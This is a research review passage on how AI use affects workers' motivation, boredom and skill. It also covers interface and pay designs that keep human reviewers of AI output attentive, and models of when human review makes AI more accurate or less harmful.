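In four experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues had more than 3,500 participants do office tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both without AI (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

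According to the researchers' own summary, reprinted in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, AI improved the first piece of work, making performance reviews longer and more analytical and emails warmer. But when the ChatGPT users moved to a different task without it, their intrinsic motivation (wanting to do a task for its own sake) fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed about the same for participants who never had AI.

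Wu and colleagues think AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most interesting. They also found that people felt less in control while using it. People regained that feeling of control when they went back to working alone, but their motivation fell at that point, so a continuing lack of control can't explain the boredom. It may be a contrast effect, because writing an email from scratch could feel tedious to someone who has just watched ChatGPT write most of one. If so, people may come to like unaided work least, even though it keeps them in practice.

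The percentages are hard to interpret because a rating scale has no natural zero. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, an 11% fall from a rating of 5 would be about half a point. The experiments measured boredom with one task, which is narrower than the claim in Braun's headline that AI makes employees "bored with their jobs". The researchers warn that heavy use of AI could eventually lead to burnout and lower job satisfaction, but they can't show this from a pair of tasks.

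### Excitement at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, seems to point the other way. In mid-2024, 791 of the company's professionals each spent a day working on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Before and after the task, participants rated their positive emotions (enthusiasm, energy and excitement) and negative emotions (anxiety, frustration and distress).

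The table compares each group with people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations:

| How they worked | Quality of the solution | Change in positive emotions |
|---|---|---|
| In pairs, without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 |
| In pairs, with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 |

Negative emotions also fell by 0.23 standard deviations among people who worked alone with AI, relative to those without it. Greater confidence doesn't explain the better mood, since AI users were about 9 percentage points less likely to expect their solution to rank in the top 10%, even though their solutions were better on average. In Hemmer and colleagues' image-labelling experiment, by contrast, satisfaction and self-efficacy both rose.

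Some of the excitement may have come from the programme itself. Participants had signed up for a company programme to learn about generative AI, and only the AI groups received an hour's training in how to use the tool. The researchers took the first emotion ratings after assigning people to groups, so that initial delight or disappointment would not count towards the measured change. But people in the groups without AI could still have lost enthusiasm during the day, because they had come to learn about it.

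These results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues because the two teams measured feelings at different times. The Procter & Gamble professionals rated their emotions just after working with AI, whereas the loss of motivation in Wu and colleagues' experiments appeared on a later task without it. The professionals did not do a later task without AI, and they might have become bored too if they had.

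The professionals also had more reason to care about the result, because the best proposals would go to the leaders of their business units. Many submitted solutions in which AI had written more than three-quarters of the sentences, so they evidently didn't need to write most of the text themselves to enjoy the day. They may have contributed a great deal through their instructions and choice of ideas.

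### When people think AI did the creative part

In those experiments, AI changed both the work and what people believed about it. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, isolated the effect of belief. In early 2025 they surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. All respondents judged the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. A random half read that AI marketing software had written the slogans, and the other half that a marketing professional had.

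Respondents rated how meaningful they found the task, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after judging the slogans. Ratings fell by 0.09 points more, or about 0.07 standard deviations, when the slogans carried the AI label. This effect is tiny and statistically significant only when the researchers combine the two countries. Doing the task had a larger effect, since Dutch respondents who thought a person had written the slogans rated it 0.47 points less meaningful afterwards.

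To measure voluntary effort, the researchers let respondents offer a slogan of their own at the end, and about 26% did so. The AI label made people 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer one, a relative fall of about 13%. The estimated fall was 4.4 points in the Netherlands and 0.5 points in the United States, although the difference between the countries could be due to chance. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, a summary by the same researchers, reports similar effects in both countries, which describes the result for meaning better than the result for effort.

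Like reviewers, the respondents judged work they had not produced. Nikolova and colleagues had considered that the AI label might make this role feel more important, because human quality control could matter more when a machine has written the text. On average, the label did not have this effect. But respondents rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive when they thought AI had written them, so the task may have seemed less worthwhile because the campaign seemed worse.

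It is also unclear how far the finding on effort applies to oversight, because offering a new slogan takes creativity and the researchers did not measure how carefully people judged the existing ones. They cite an earlier experiment by Abel and Johnson that found the opposite. People who thought AI had written a short story later transcribed about 19% more words than people who thought a person had written it. The two results are hard to compare, however, because only people who had chosen to continue did the transcription.

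### Which tasks do workers want to hand over?

Giving AI a task that a worker dislikes could improve the worker's job. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers about computer-based tasks from their own occupations, 844 tasks in total. Workers first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether losing it might threaten their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI to do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

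The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Strong preferences were rare. About 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. When workers gave a rating of at least 3, their most common reason was that giving the task to AI would free up time for more valuable work (69%). Other reasons were that the task was repetitive (47%), that AI could improve the quality (47%), and that the task was stressful (about a quarter).

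Many workers wanted help with a task without giving it up. In 45% of the occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the AI. Developers were not always building what workers wanted. Shao and colleagues matched tasks with companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, and 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers had relatively little desire to hand over. Workers who expressed concerns about AI most often worried that it was inaccurate or unreliable. AI has improved since the survey ended in May 2025, so some workers may now be more willing to delegate.

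AI may also be well suited to tasks that people like. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 workers rate 171 familiar tasks on 33 questions about meaningful work, then used a language model to imitate workers' ratings for 10,131 tasks. Using an index based on patents, they compared computer-based tasks that AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up with tasks it was less likely to affect.

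The tasks more exposed to AI, such as an art director's first sketch of a layout, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do them. The less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness, in-person contact and relationships, as when a counsellor helps a student whose personal and academic problems are connected.

These differences are small, and most of the ratings came from a model. Ranjit and colleagues counted a difference as meaningful if it reached 0.1 points on a five-point scale, but the model's rating of a task typically differed from a worker's by about 1.1 points. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias, such as rating every creative task as enjoyable, would not. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the human ratings, the results for happiness and freedom held up, but the result for creativity did not.

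Exposure also measures only which tasks AI could do. If employers gave AI all of those tasks, workers might lose some they enjoy, but the remaining work would involve more contact with other people, which many workers find satisfying. The survey by Shao and colleagues suggests that workers would often choose to give up the repetitive tasks and keep a share of the rest.

### Would managers accept worse results to keep work enjoyable?

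Workers often don't get to choose, so the outcome depends partly on how much weight managers give to enjoyment. For *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues asked 800 people in the United States to play the role of a manager and assign projects to either a person or an AI. For each project, participants saw two numbers:

- the person's expected accuracy minus the AI's, from −35 to 35 points;
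- how much the person would enjoy the project compared with their usual task, from −100 ("much less enjoyable") to 100 ("much more enjoyable").

The researchers described the choices with a model in which both numbers affect the probability of choosing the person:

probability = σ(a + b × accuracy difference + c × enjoyment)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the choices. Dividing b by c gives the number of enjoyment points that offset one point of accuracy.

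In the first experiment, with 200 participants, the exchange rate was 3.46 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, the person had to enjoy the project about 35 points more to have the same chance of getting it. Participants gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant project (a rate of 3.0) than to giving someone a pleasant one (4.1).

The other 600 participants also saw whether each project had low, medium or high stakes. The exchange rate was 2.96 at low stakes, 4.03 at medium stakes and 6.11 at high stakes. A person would need about 30 extra points of enjoyment to offset the same 10-point advantage for the AI on a low-stakes project, and about 61 on a high-stakes one.

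The exact exchange rates mean little outside the experiment because they depend on the enjoyment scale. If the scale had run from −10 to 10 and people had made the same choices, the first rate would have been 0.35. The increase in the rate as the stakes rose is more informative, since the scale stayed the same.

The workers were also imaginary, and the screen showed participants exactly how much each one would enjoy a project. Participants lost nothing by being generous. A real manager would have to guess how much someone would enjoy a project and might have to answer for poor results. But the experiment also removed reasons to care about enjoyment. Each project went to a different, randomly chosen worker, so participants did not have to worry about someone becoming unhappy over time and leaving.

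According to the instructions, the accuracy figures already accounted for the worker's effort. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to monitoring jobs, where boredom can cause people to miss errors. A manager who ignores enjoyment because the stakes are high could leave the overseer bored and lose some of the accuracy they were trying to protect.

Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models, since employers may use AI to decide who does what. Most of the models also considered enjoyment, but they were more sensitive to the stakes than people were. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 gave enjoyment more weight than people did, while at high stakes 19 gave it less weight than people did. Five models always chose the more accurate worker at high stakes when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted.

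### Monitoring AI as a job

Delegation can also add a task, because someone may have to check what the AI has done. People seem to like this work less when approval is all that remains of their role. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone, and then another with ChatGPT on a second day. They randomly assigned the students to three ways of working with it:

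- ChatGPT did everything and the student approved or rejected the results;
- the student came up with the idea and outline, and ChatGPT drafted and edited the story;
- the student and ChatGPT worked together throughout.

All three groups took about the same time. Students who only approved were less satisfied than the others, and they rated the process as less flexible with AI (4.31 on a seven-point scale) than without it (5.10). One described feeling "super removed from the content of the story". In their written reflections, these students also expressed less pride in the result.

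These comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. After Hosanagar and Ahn adjusted for how each student had rated the first day, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. The approval role was also unusually restrictive because students were instructed not to offer their own ideas. Reviewers who can correct an AI's work, or who prevent a serious mistake, may find the job more rewarding.

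Experiments about imaginary jobs found similar results. Nikolova and colleagues cite Sadeghian and colleagues, whose participants found a job more meaningful if they interacted with the AI, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome than if they only supervised. They also cite Zhang and Amos, whose participants considered creative work less meaningful when it meant correcting an AI's output, largely because it gave them less autonomy and less chance to use their skills.

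Responsibility may make monitoring more satisfying if the person can influence the outcome. Hallsworth notes that motivation and the sense of responsibility both weaken when people feel they have lost control. An employer who holds reviewers responsible but gives them no time to review would give them the stress of accountability without the control that might make it worthwhile.

A Boston Consulting Group survey linked a high degree of AI oversight to mental fatigue. According to Hallsworth, participants described a "fog" or "buzzing", with headaches, slower decisions and difficulty focusing. Some had to step away from their computers to recover. The researchers suggest that productivity may start to fall once people use four or more AI tools at the same time.

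However, people in the survey who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to AI felt much better. Whether delegation is a relief or a burden may depend on whether people trust the result or have to check it closely. The survey doesn't establish this, because people with a lot of AI to oversee may already have had more demanding jobs.

Boredom is more likely when the AI rarely needs correcting. Hallsworth expects this to be especially hard on professionals who supervise the work that used to define them, such as radiologists who watch an AI interpret scans. He speculates that some might reject its outputs out of boredom or resentment, which would cause bad overrides unrelated to skill.

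Some people like delegating tasks to AI. Hallsworth reports that programmers he met in the San Francisco area compared supervising dozens of agents to a promotion into management. Others wonder whether someone who uses AI is still a "real coder". Delegation may benefit people who enjoyed building the finished product, but those who enjoyed writing the code may lose what they liked most about the job.

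### Job satisfaction over time

Longer-term evidence suggests that the initial pleasure of using AI can fade. Nikolova and colleagues cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) with 444 professionals who did realistic writing tasks. Access to ChatGPT raised their job satisfaction, but the effect had disappeared two weeks later. The researchers who studied Procter & Gamble measured excitement on a single day, so it might have faded too.

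Studies of whole workforces find little effect on satisfaction. Giuntella and colleagues (2025), reviewed by Nikolova and colleagues, found that working in an occupation more exposed to AI was generally unrelated to job or life satisfaction, though people who worked directly with AI had slightly lower wellbeing. In Finland, Bryson and colleagues (2026) found no relationship between how intensively people used AI and their job satisfaction, but heavier users were slightly more engaged in their work.

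These results may be weak partly because most people have not given AI much of their work. Nikolova and colleagues cite survey data from early 2026 in which 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it accounted for only 5.2% of all working hours. If users work average hours, that is about 12% of their time, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week. Claude Code users spend far longer than that with AI, so they would be a better group to study for large changes.

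An overall job satisfaction rating can stay the same even when workers' satisfaction with individual tasks changes. An engineer might be glad to stop writing routine tests but miss designing features and dislike reviewing an agent's code, and still give the job the same score as before. To detect these changes, researchers would have to survey workers before and after they start delegating, ask separately about the tasks they gave up, kept and gained, and compare their answers with those of colleagues whose work did not change.

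## Which working arrangements preserve skill and attention, and do workers accept them?

The best-tested arrangement is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In several experiments this helped them resist wrong advice, though it did not reliably improve their overall results. Most other remedies, including regular work without AI and planted errors, are supported only by indirect evidence or by argument. People tend to rate the more demanding arrangements lower, but usually not by much.

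Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, covering how software presents decisions and how employers train, schedule, monitor and reward reviewers, but they did not test any themselves. Some remedies, such as having reviewers make their own judgment first, come from earlier experiments, while others extend research on fatigue and automation to AI agents. The two they label as new proposals are to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise and whether an agent's writing becomes easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

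### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An employer can set up software to hide the AI's answer until the worker has entered their own. The worker can then compare the two answers, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two milder designs in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed results from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, some saw it only if they clicked a button, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Researchers call these last three designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they push people to think before accepting an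 answer.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it on questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so deciding first may be no better than a short wait.

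Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that the forcing designs lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when it was right. If these effects stayed the same, the designs would lower overall accuracy when the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. The 5-point loss could be due to chance, but employers with an accurate AI should probably use forcing designs only where missing an AI error does far more harm than overriding a correct answer.

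Studies of professionals and trainees had similar results. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists leaned more towards the AI's findings when they saw those findings immediately than when they made their own diagnosis first. There was hardly any difference for findings that were critical or life-threatening for the animal. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that trainee teachers benefited from judging first mainly when the AI's advice was wrong.

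Judging first can lower accuracy when the AI is better than the person. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% overall, and those who saw it after making their own judgment scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, so relying on it worked well in these cases.

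People may also defer to the AI after recording a different view. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians entered a diagnosis and then saw the AI's. When the two differed, they switched to the AI's 79% of the time. The AI's diagnosis was correct in 96% of these switches. Professors of otology switched less often (66%) than senior residents (84%) or junior residents (80%).

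Employers can also use the recorded first answers to track unaided performance without switching the AI off. The measure is imperfect, because workers may not try as hard when they know the AI's answer is coming.

The extra effort can also backfire. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Pan and colleagues (2024) had people write their own response before seeing the AI's. Participants found this too much effort and relied on the AI more once they no longer had to do it, possibly to save effort. An employer who requires independent judgement for some tasks should check whether people become less careful with the others.

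### Questions and planning steps

Software can also show people questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

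People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans. They did significantly better than the "what if" group, but not significantly better than people who were given no questions. In the paper's adjusted analysis, the assumptions group was reportedly less accurate than the group with no questions. This contradicts the raw results and may be a reporting error. The experiment is weak evidence that such questions help, and better evidence that the choice of question matters.

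In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 workers to write two professional briefs with a chatbot. For the first brief, about half of them used a "scaffold", a set of panels where they specified the reader, purpose and scope, then chose an approach and structure, before the AI wrote anything. Nobody had the scaffold for the second brief.

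Scaffolded workers wrote better briefs both times, by 0.29 standard deviations on the first and 0.21 on the second. A language model did the main scoring, but human raters who judged a sample also favoured the scaffolded group. On the second brief, scaffolded workers gave the chatbot clearer goals and split the work into steps more often.

However, workers who used the scaffold took longer on the first brief (27.8 minutes, compared with 16.4 for the others). They also reported a higher mental load (4.7 against 4.0 on a ten-point scale). On five-point scales, they rated the AI's helpfulness 0.34 points lower and their own control 0.25 points lower. The difference in mental load largely disappeared on the second brief.

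Three days later, 65% of the scaffolded workers who answered a follow-up survey could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Only 159 people answered, and remembering a topic is an easy test. Both briefs involved AI, so the experiment shows that people learned to direct a chatbot better, but it did not test whether they could write better without one or catch its mistakes.

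### Regular work without AI

The most direct remedy for lost practice is to have people regularly do the task themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, along with periodic retraining. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that an AI system that assigns work should occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise have given to an AI, purely to maintain their skills. Experts could also be required to explain their judgements or list the ways a decision might fail. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, did not test these design ideas.

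The colonoscopy studies offer indirect evidence on how much unaided practice is enough to maintain skill. The Polish and Japanese doctors all alternated between assisted and unaided work, but only the Polish doctors' unaided performance fell. If AI caused that fall, alternating did not prevent it. Neither study had a comparison group that always used AI, so they cannot show how much the unaided work helped.

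When the AI is better at a task, workers who practice by doing it without AI will tend to produce worse results. They may also dislike the practice, since people in Wu and colleagues' experiments grew more bored when they moved from using ChatGPT to doing a task alone. An employer could limit the loss of quality by having the AI do the same task in parallel and using the better answer, though someone would have to compare the two. Explaining what the practice is for might make workers dislike it less, but that is a guess.

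### Staged access for trainees

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system should help junior workers build skill by tracking each one's progress and assigning tasks just beyond what they can already do. The AI would provide templates and partial solutions at first, then withdraw this help as the trainee improves. They prefer this to having trainees watch an AI work.

An employer could instead withhold AI until a trainee passes a test without it. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some support to working alone first. Students who had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model did no better at the time, but gained the most on a later task without AI. They also cite a study in which people who practised with AI-written examples put in less effort, yet wrote better cover letters unaided afterwards. Trainees may therefore learn from good AI-written examples,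 which a blanket ban would rule out.

The guided tutor in the Turkish school experiment avoided the harm done by the open chatbot, but did not raise exam scores. Similarly, staged access could prevent never-skilling but produce no better experts than ordinary training. It would also take up trainees' time, and someone would have to test them, because polished AI-assisted work does not show when they are ready for the next stage.

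### Rotation, breaks and limits on reviewing

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and splitting long or high-stakes monitoring among several people. Agents could also finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so reviewers make fewer decisions. Automated checks could handle properties that need no judgement.

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers were less likely to refuse the dangerous command later in a session, which gives some reason to limit session length. But if most people approve a dangerous command even when they are fresh, a break can at best return them to that low rate of refusal.

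A drawback of both rotation and rest breaks is that the person coming in does not know what the system has been doing. The operators Bainbridge described arrived up to half an hour early to find out. This matters little for separate items, such as short pull requests, but when an agent is halfway through a long task, frequent handovers could cause the loss of awareness they are supposed to prevent.

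A cap on daily reviewing also reduces how much work people can check, so the employer has to hire more reviewers, leave some work unchecked or slow the AI down. Without one of these measures, reviewers would probably rush.

### Planted errors

An employer can insert known errors into an AI's output and count how many the reviewer catches. The errors must not take effect if the reviewer approves them. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can reveal inattention, but it did not test whether people become more careful when they know some errors are planted.

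Judging one reviewer's detection rate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. If 1% of outputs contain a planted error, a reviewer would need to check 2,000 outputs to encounter 20. One missed error is therefore a poor reason to retrain someone, although pooling results across a team could reveal a decline much sooner.

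Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Measures also become less informative once people have a reason to manipulate them. For example, a reviewer whose employer tracks review time can leave a page open without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game this way, but workers may feel their employer is trying to trick them.

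### Pay for careful checking

In theory, paying people to catch planted errors would keep the cost of keeping them vigilant from rising as the AI's own mistakes become rarer. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tested a different bonus, which rewarded people for solving a problem themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer and confidence level for each photograph, and could accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves.

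All three pay schemes had the same maximum payout. The last column multiplies average accuracy by the average number of images completed:

| Pay for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images completed | Images correct (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 | 16.3 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving any image oneself | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 | 17.0 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving an image oneself when the AI was less confident | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 | 15.4 |

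Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point, but people completed fewer images and so got fewer right in total. They also reported a higher mental load, which accounted for about a quarter of the fall in completed images.

The targeted bonus seemed to help most on images that people usually classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. Holstein and colleagues report even the one-point overall gain as statistically significant, but with 60 people in each group, a difference that small (0.09 standard deviations) could easily be due to chance. The analysis appears to have treated statistical weights as if they were extra participants.

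The flat bonus encouraged people to game the scheme. Some participants said they chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. The rate at which people chose to solve an image and then gave the same answer as the AI rose from 17% to 45%. Part of that rise must be honest agreement, because people who solve more images themselves will match the AI more often.

Employers could also remove incentives to be careless. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets for the volume of output and having work reviewed by people who don't benefit from its approval. These are also proposals, but the second is easy to apply to code, where someone other than the engineer who asked an agent for a change can approve it.

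### Do the cases that suit people give them enough practice?

In Hemmer and colleagues' earlier experiment, people were more satisfied when an AI gave them images that people tend to recognise. But they would get little practice at the cases the AI keeps and would rarely see its mistakes, so this arrangement alone prepares them poorly to oversee the AI.

One solution would be to also give people a random sample of the AI's cases to answer before they see its answers. This would provide practice, measure unaided performance and help to estimate how often the AI is wrong. It need not make the work much less pleasant. In that experiment, people were right on about 84% of the images the AI gave them and would have been right on about 64% of those it kept. Someone who received 17 images chosen by the AI and 5 drawn at random from those it kept would be right about 80% of the time, compared with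 67% for people who worked alone on random images.

If people's answers replaced the AI's on those five images, the pair would lose less than one correct answer. We don't know whether five images are enough to maintain skill. Singh and colleagues' model implies that people may need to take part in most of the work, but its percentages depend on untested assumptions about learning.

Trainees need different tasks from other workers. Tomašev and colleagues would give them tasks hard enough to teach them something, so trainees would fail more often and might feel less capable while they learn.

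### Do people dislike what keeps them alert?

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, because participants who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. But cause and effect could run the other way, since people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less. On average, participants preferred the forcing designs to having no AI, and liked them only 0.16 points less than immediate suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance.

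The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Other participants' ratings did not change significantly with the forcing designs, but theirs fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Yet they benefited at least as much. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy in finding the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29%, compared with 9% to 26% among the others. Perhaps they would have thought about the question anyway and found the interruption annoying, though the experiment did not test this.

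In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the two kinds of question together as more helpful than either kind alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce their acceptance of faulty plans. Kewenig and colleagues found the clearest conflict: their scaffold improved the work but lowered people's opinion of the AI. They point out that workers may decline an optional tool like this, since they feel the effort immediately and may never see how much better the result is. On the second brief, 40% of all participants pasted in much of the task description as a prompt, despite a bonus for the best work.

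More effort does not always make people less satisfied. Hosanagar and Ahn's students seemed to prefer contributing to a story over approving it. People may accept effort more readily when it is part of making something than when it interrupts them. If so, that would be a reason to give reviewers some of the work rather than add more prompts.

The ratings all come from short sessions, and someone's opinion of a tool is not the same as task satisfaction. The main experiments also measured different things:

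| Experiment | Workers' reactions | Catching the AI's errors | Lasting unaided skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Liking, trust, difficulty | Yes | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Helpfulness, mental load | Yes | No |
| Kewenig and colleagues | Helpfulness, control, mental load | No | No |
| Holstein and colleagues | Mental load | Indirectly, through accuracy | No |

As far as is known, none of the studies discussed here measured satisfaction, skill and error detection together. Employers therefore can't tell from this evidence which arrangement best balances the three, or whether workers who dislike an arrangement at first come to accept it.

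Several researchers suggest using the demanding arrangements only in the cases that need them. Buçinca and colleagues would use them where they are likely to improve the decision, Ashktorab and colleagues where the AI is not highly confident, and Tomašev and colleagues where the stakes or the uncertainty are high. This would annoy people less and make them less likely to approve constant requests out of habit. But if the software uses the AI's own confidence to choose which cases to check, people will look least closely at its confident mistakes. Applying the same checks to a random sample of confident answers would catch some of those mistakes and give reviewers a reason to stay alert even when the AI's confidence is high.

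## Does keeping people in substantive roles make deployed AI safer?

Keeping people in substantive roles makes some deployed AI safer, but it can also make results worse. The effect depends on how often the AI is wrong, how much harm its errors do, and how often reviewers overturn the AI's good work. When an AI is much more accurate than its reviewer, letting the reviewer overrule it often lowers accuracy. Skilled people are still useful if the AI goes offline or an institution wants to stop using it, but most experiments on human oversight don't measure these benefits.

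### Three jobs for skilled people

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people have to judge an agent's actions while it is working, because testing beforehand is not enough. They point out that developers design agents to work out their own steps, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. Testing long sequences also costs far more than testing single answers, and most organisations that deploy agents cannot afford to test them thoroughly. Errors will therefore remain after testing, but it does not follow that people will catch them.

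Skilled people can reduce harm by catching errors, taking over during an outage, and keeping an institution able to refuse or change a system. Each of these tasks requires a different number of people. Suppose a hospital's AI reads 1,000 scans a day. A radiologist works seven hours a day and needs two minutes to check one of the AI's readings, or ten minutes to read a scan unaided.

| Job | Work per day | Radiologists needed |
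|---|---|---|
| Check every AI reading | 33 hours | 5 |
| Read the urgent quarter of the scans during an outage | 42 hours | 6 |
| Read all the scans during an outage | 167 hours | 24 |
| Judge whether to keep, change or drop the AI | Occasional | 2 or 3 |

These figures are invented, but they show why "keep people in the loop" is too vague a policy. A hospital with five radiologists checking the AI could not run a normal service without it. Employing 24 all year to cover a few days of outages would be very expensive, so the hospital might sensibly plan to postpone routine scans or keep a second AI system in reserve. If many hospitals used the same supplier, an outage would affect them all at once, so they could not lend each other staff.

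The jobs also require different abilities. Taking over requires fallback skill, while checking may require only the ability to recognise a bad reading. To drop a system, an institution needs a few people who know what good work looks like, know how to organise it without the AI, and have the authority to act. The Finnish accounting firm managed to replace its software, but its staff then had to relearn the calculations.

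### When a reviewer does more harm than good

A reviewer improves accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then:

change in accuracy = ec − (1 − e)w

The table applies this to 10,000 outputs and a reviewer who wrongly overturns 2% of the correct ones.

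| AI's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 300 | 190 | +1.1 points |
| 5% | 40% | 200 | 190 | +0.1 points |
| 1% | 60% | 60 | 198 | −1.4 points |

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer whose catch rate falls from 60% to 40% loses nearly all their value. If it is wrong 1% of the time, even a reviewer who catches 60% of errors lowers accuracy, because there are so many more correct outputs to spoil than errors to catch. Reviewers may also spoil more than the assumed 2% of correct outputs. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study overrode about 15% of a nearly perfect AI's recommendations. The catch rate might fall as well, since people seem to put in less effort when they expect the AI to be right.

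Accuracy counts every mistake equally, however, and some mistakes do far more harm than others. If a missed error does H times as much harm as a wrongly overturned output, review reduces total harm when:

H > (1 − e)w / (ec)

For the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs, H must exceed about 0.6 if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, 3.3 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and 33 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Review could easily be worthwhile even with a very reliable agent when an engineer checks its commands, because blocking a harmless command may waste only a few minutes, while approving a dangerous one may destroy a database. The case for review is weaker in cancer screening, where a wrong override can mean dismissing a tumour that the AI had found.

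A reviewer's effect on safety also depends on which errors they catch. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. Five are serious and do 100 units of harm each, and the other 95 do one unit each. Every correct output that a reviewer spoils also does one unit of harm. One reviewer catches 60% of the minor errors and 20% of the serious ones, for a total of 58. Another catches 20% of the minor errors and 60% of the serious ones, for a total of 22. If both spoil 198 correct outputs, the first increases total harm by 41 units and the second reduces it by 121. An employer who counted only the number of errors caught would keep the first reviewer instead of the second.

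Employers can improve these results with the same reviewers. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are among the 1,000 outputs where the AI is most likely to be wrong. A reviewer who checks only those outputs, and is as accurate as the one in the table, corrects 36 errors and spoils about 19 correct outputs. Accuracy then rises by 0.2 points instead of falling by 1.4, even though nobody looks for the other 40 errors. Requiring a second opinion before an override takes effect could also reduce how many correct outputs are spoiled, but it would add some delay.

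### Do people and AI do better together?

The broadest evidence against routine human review is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

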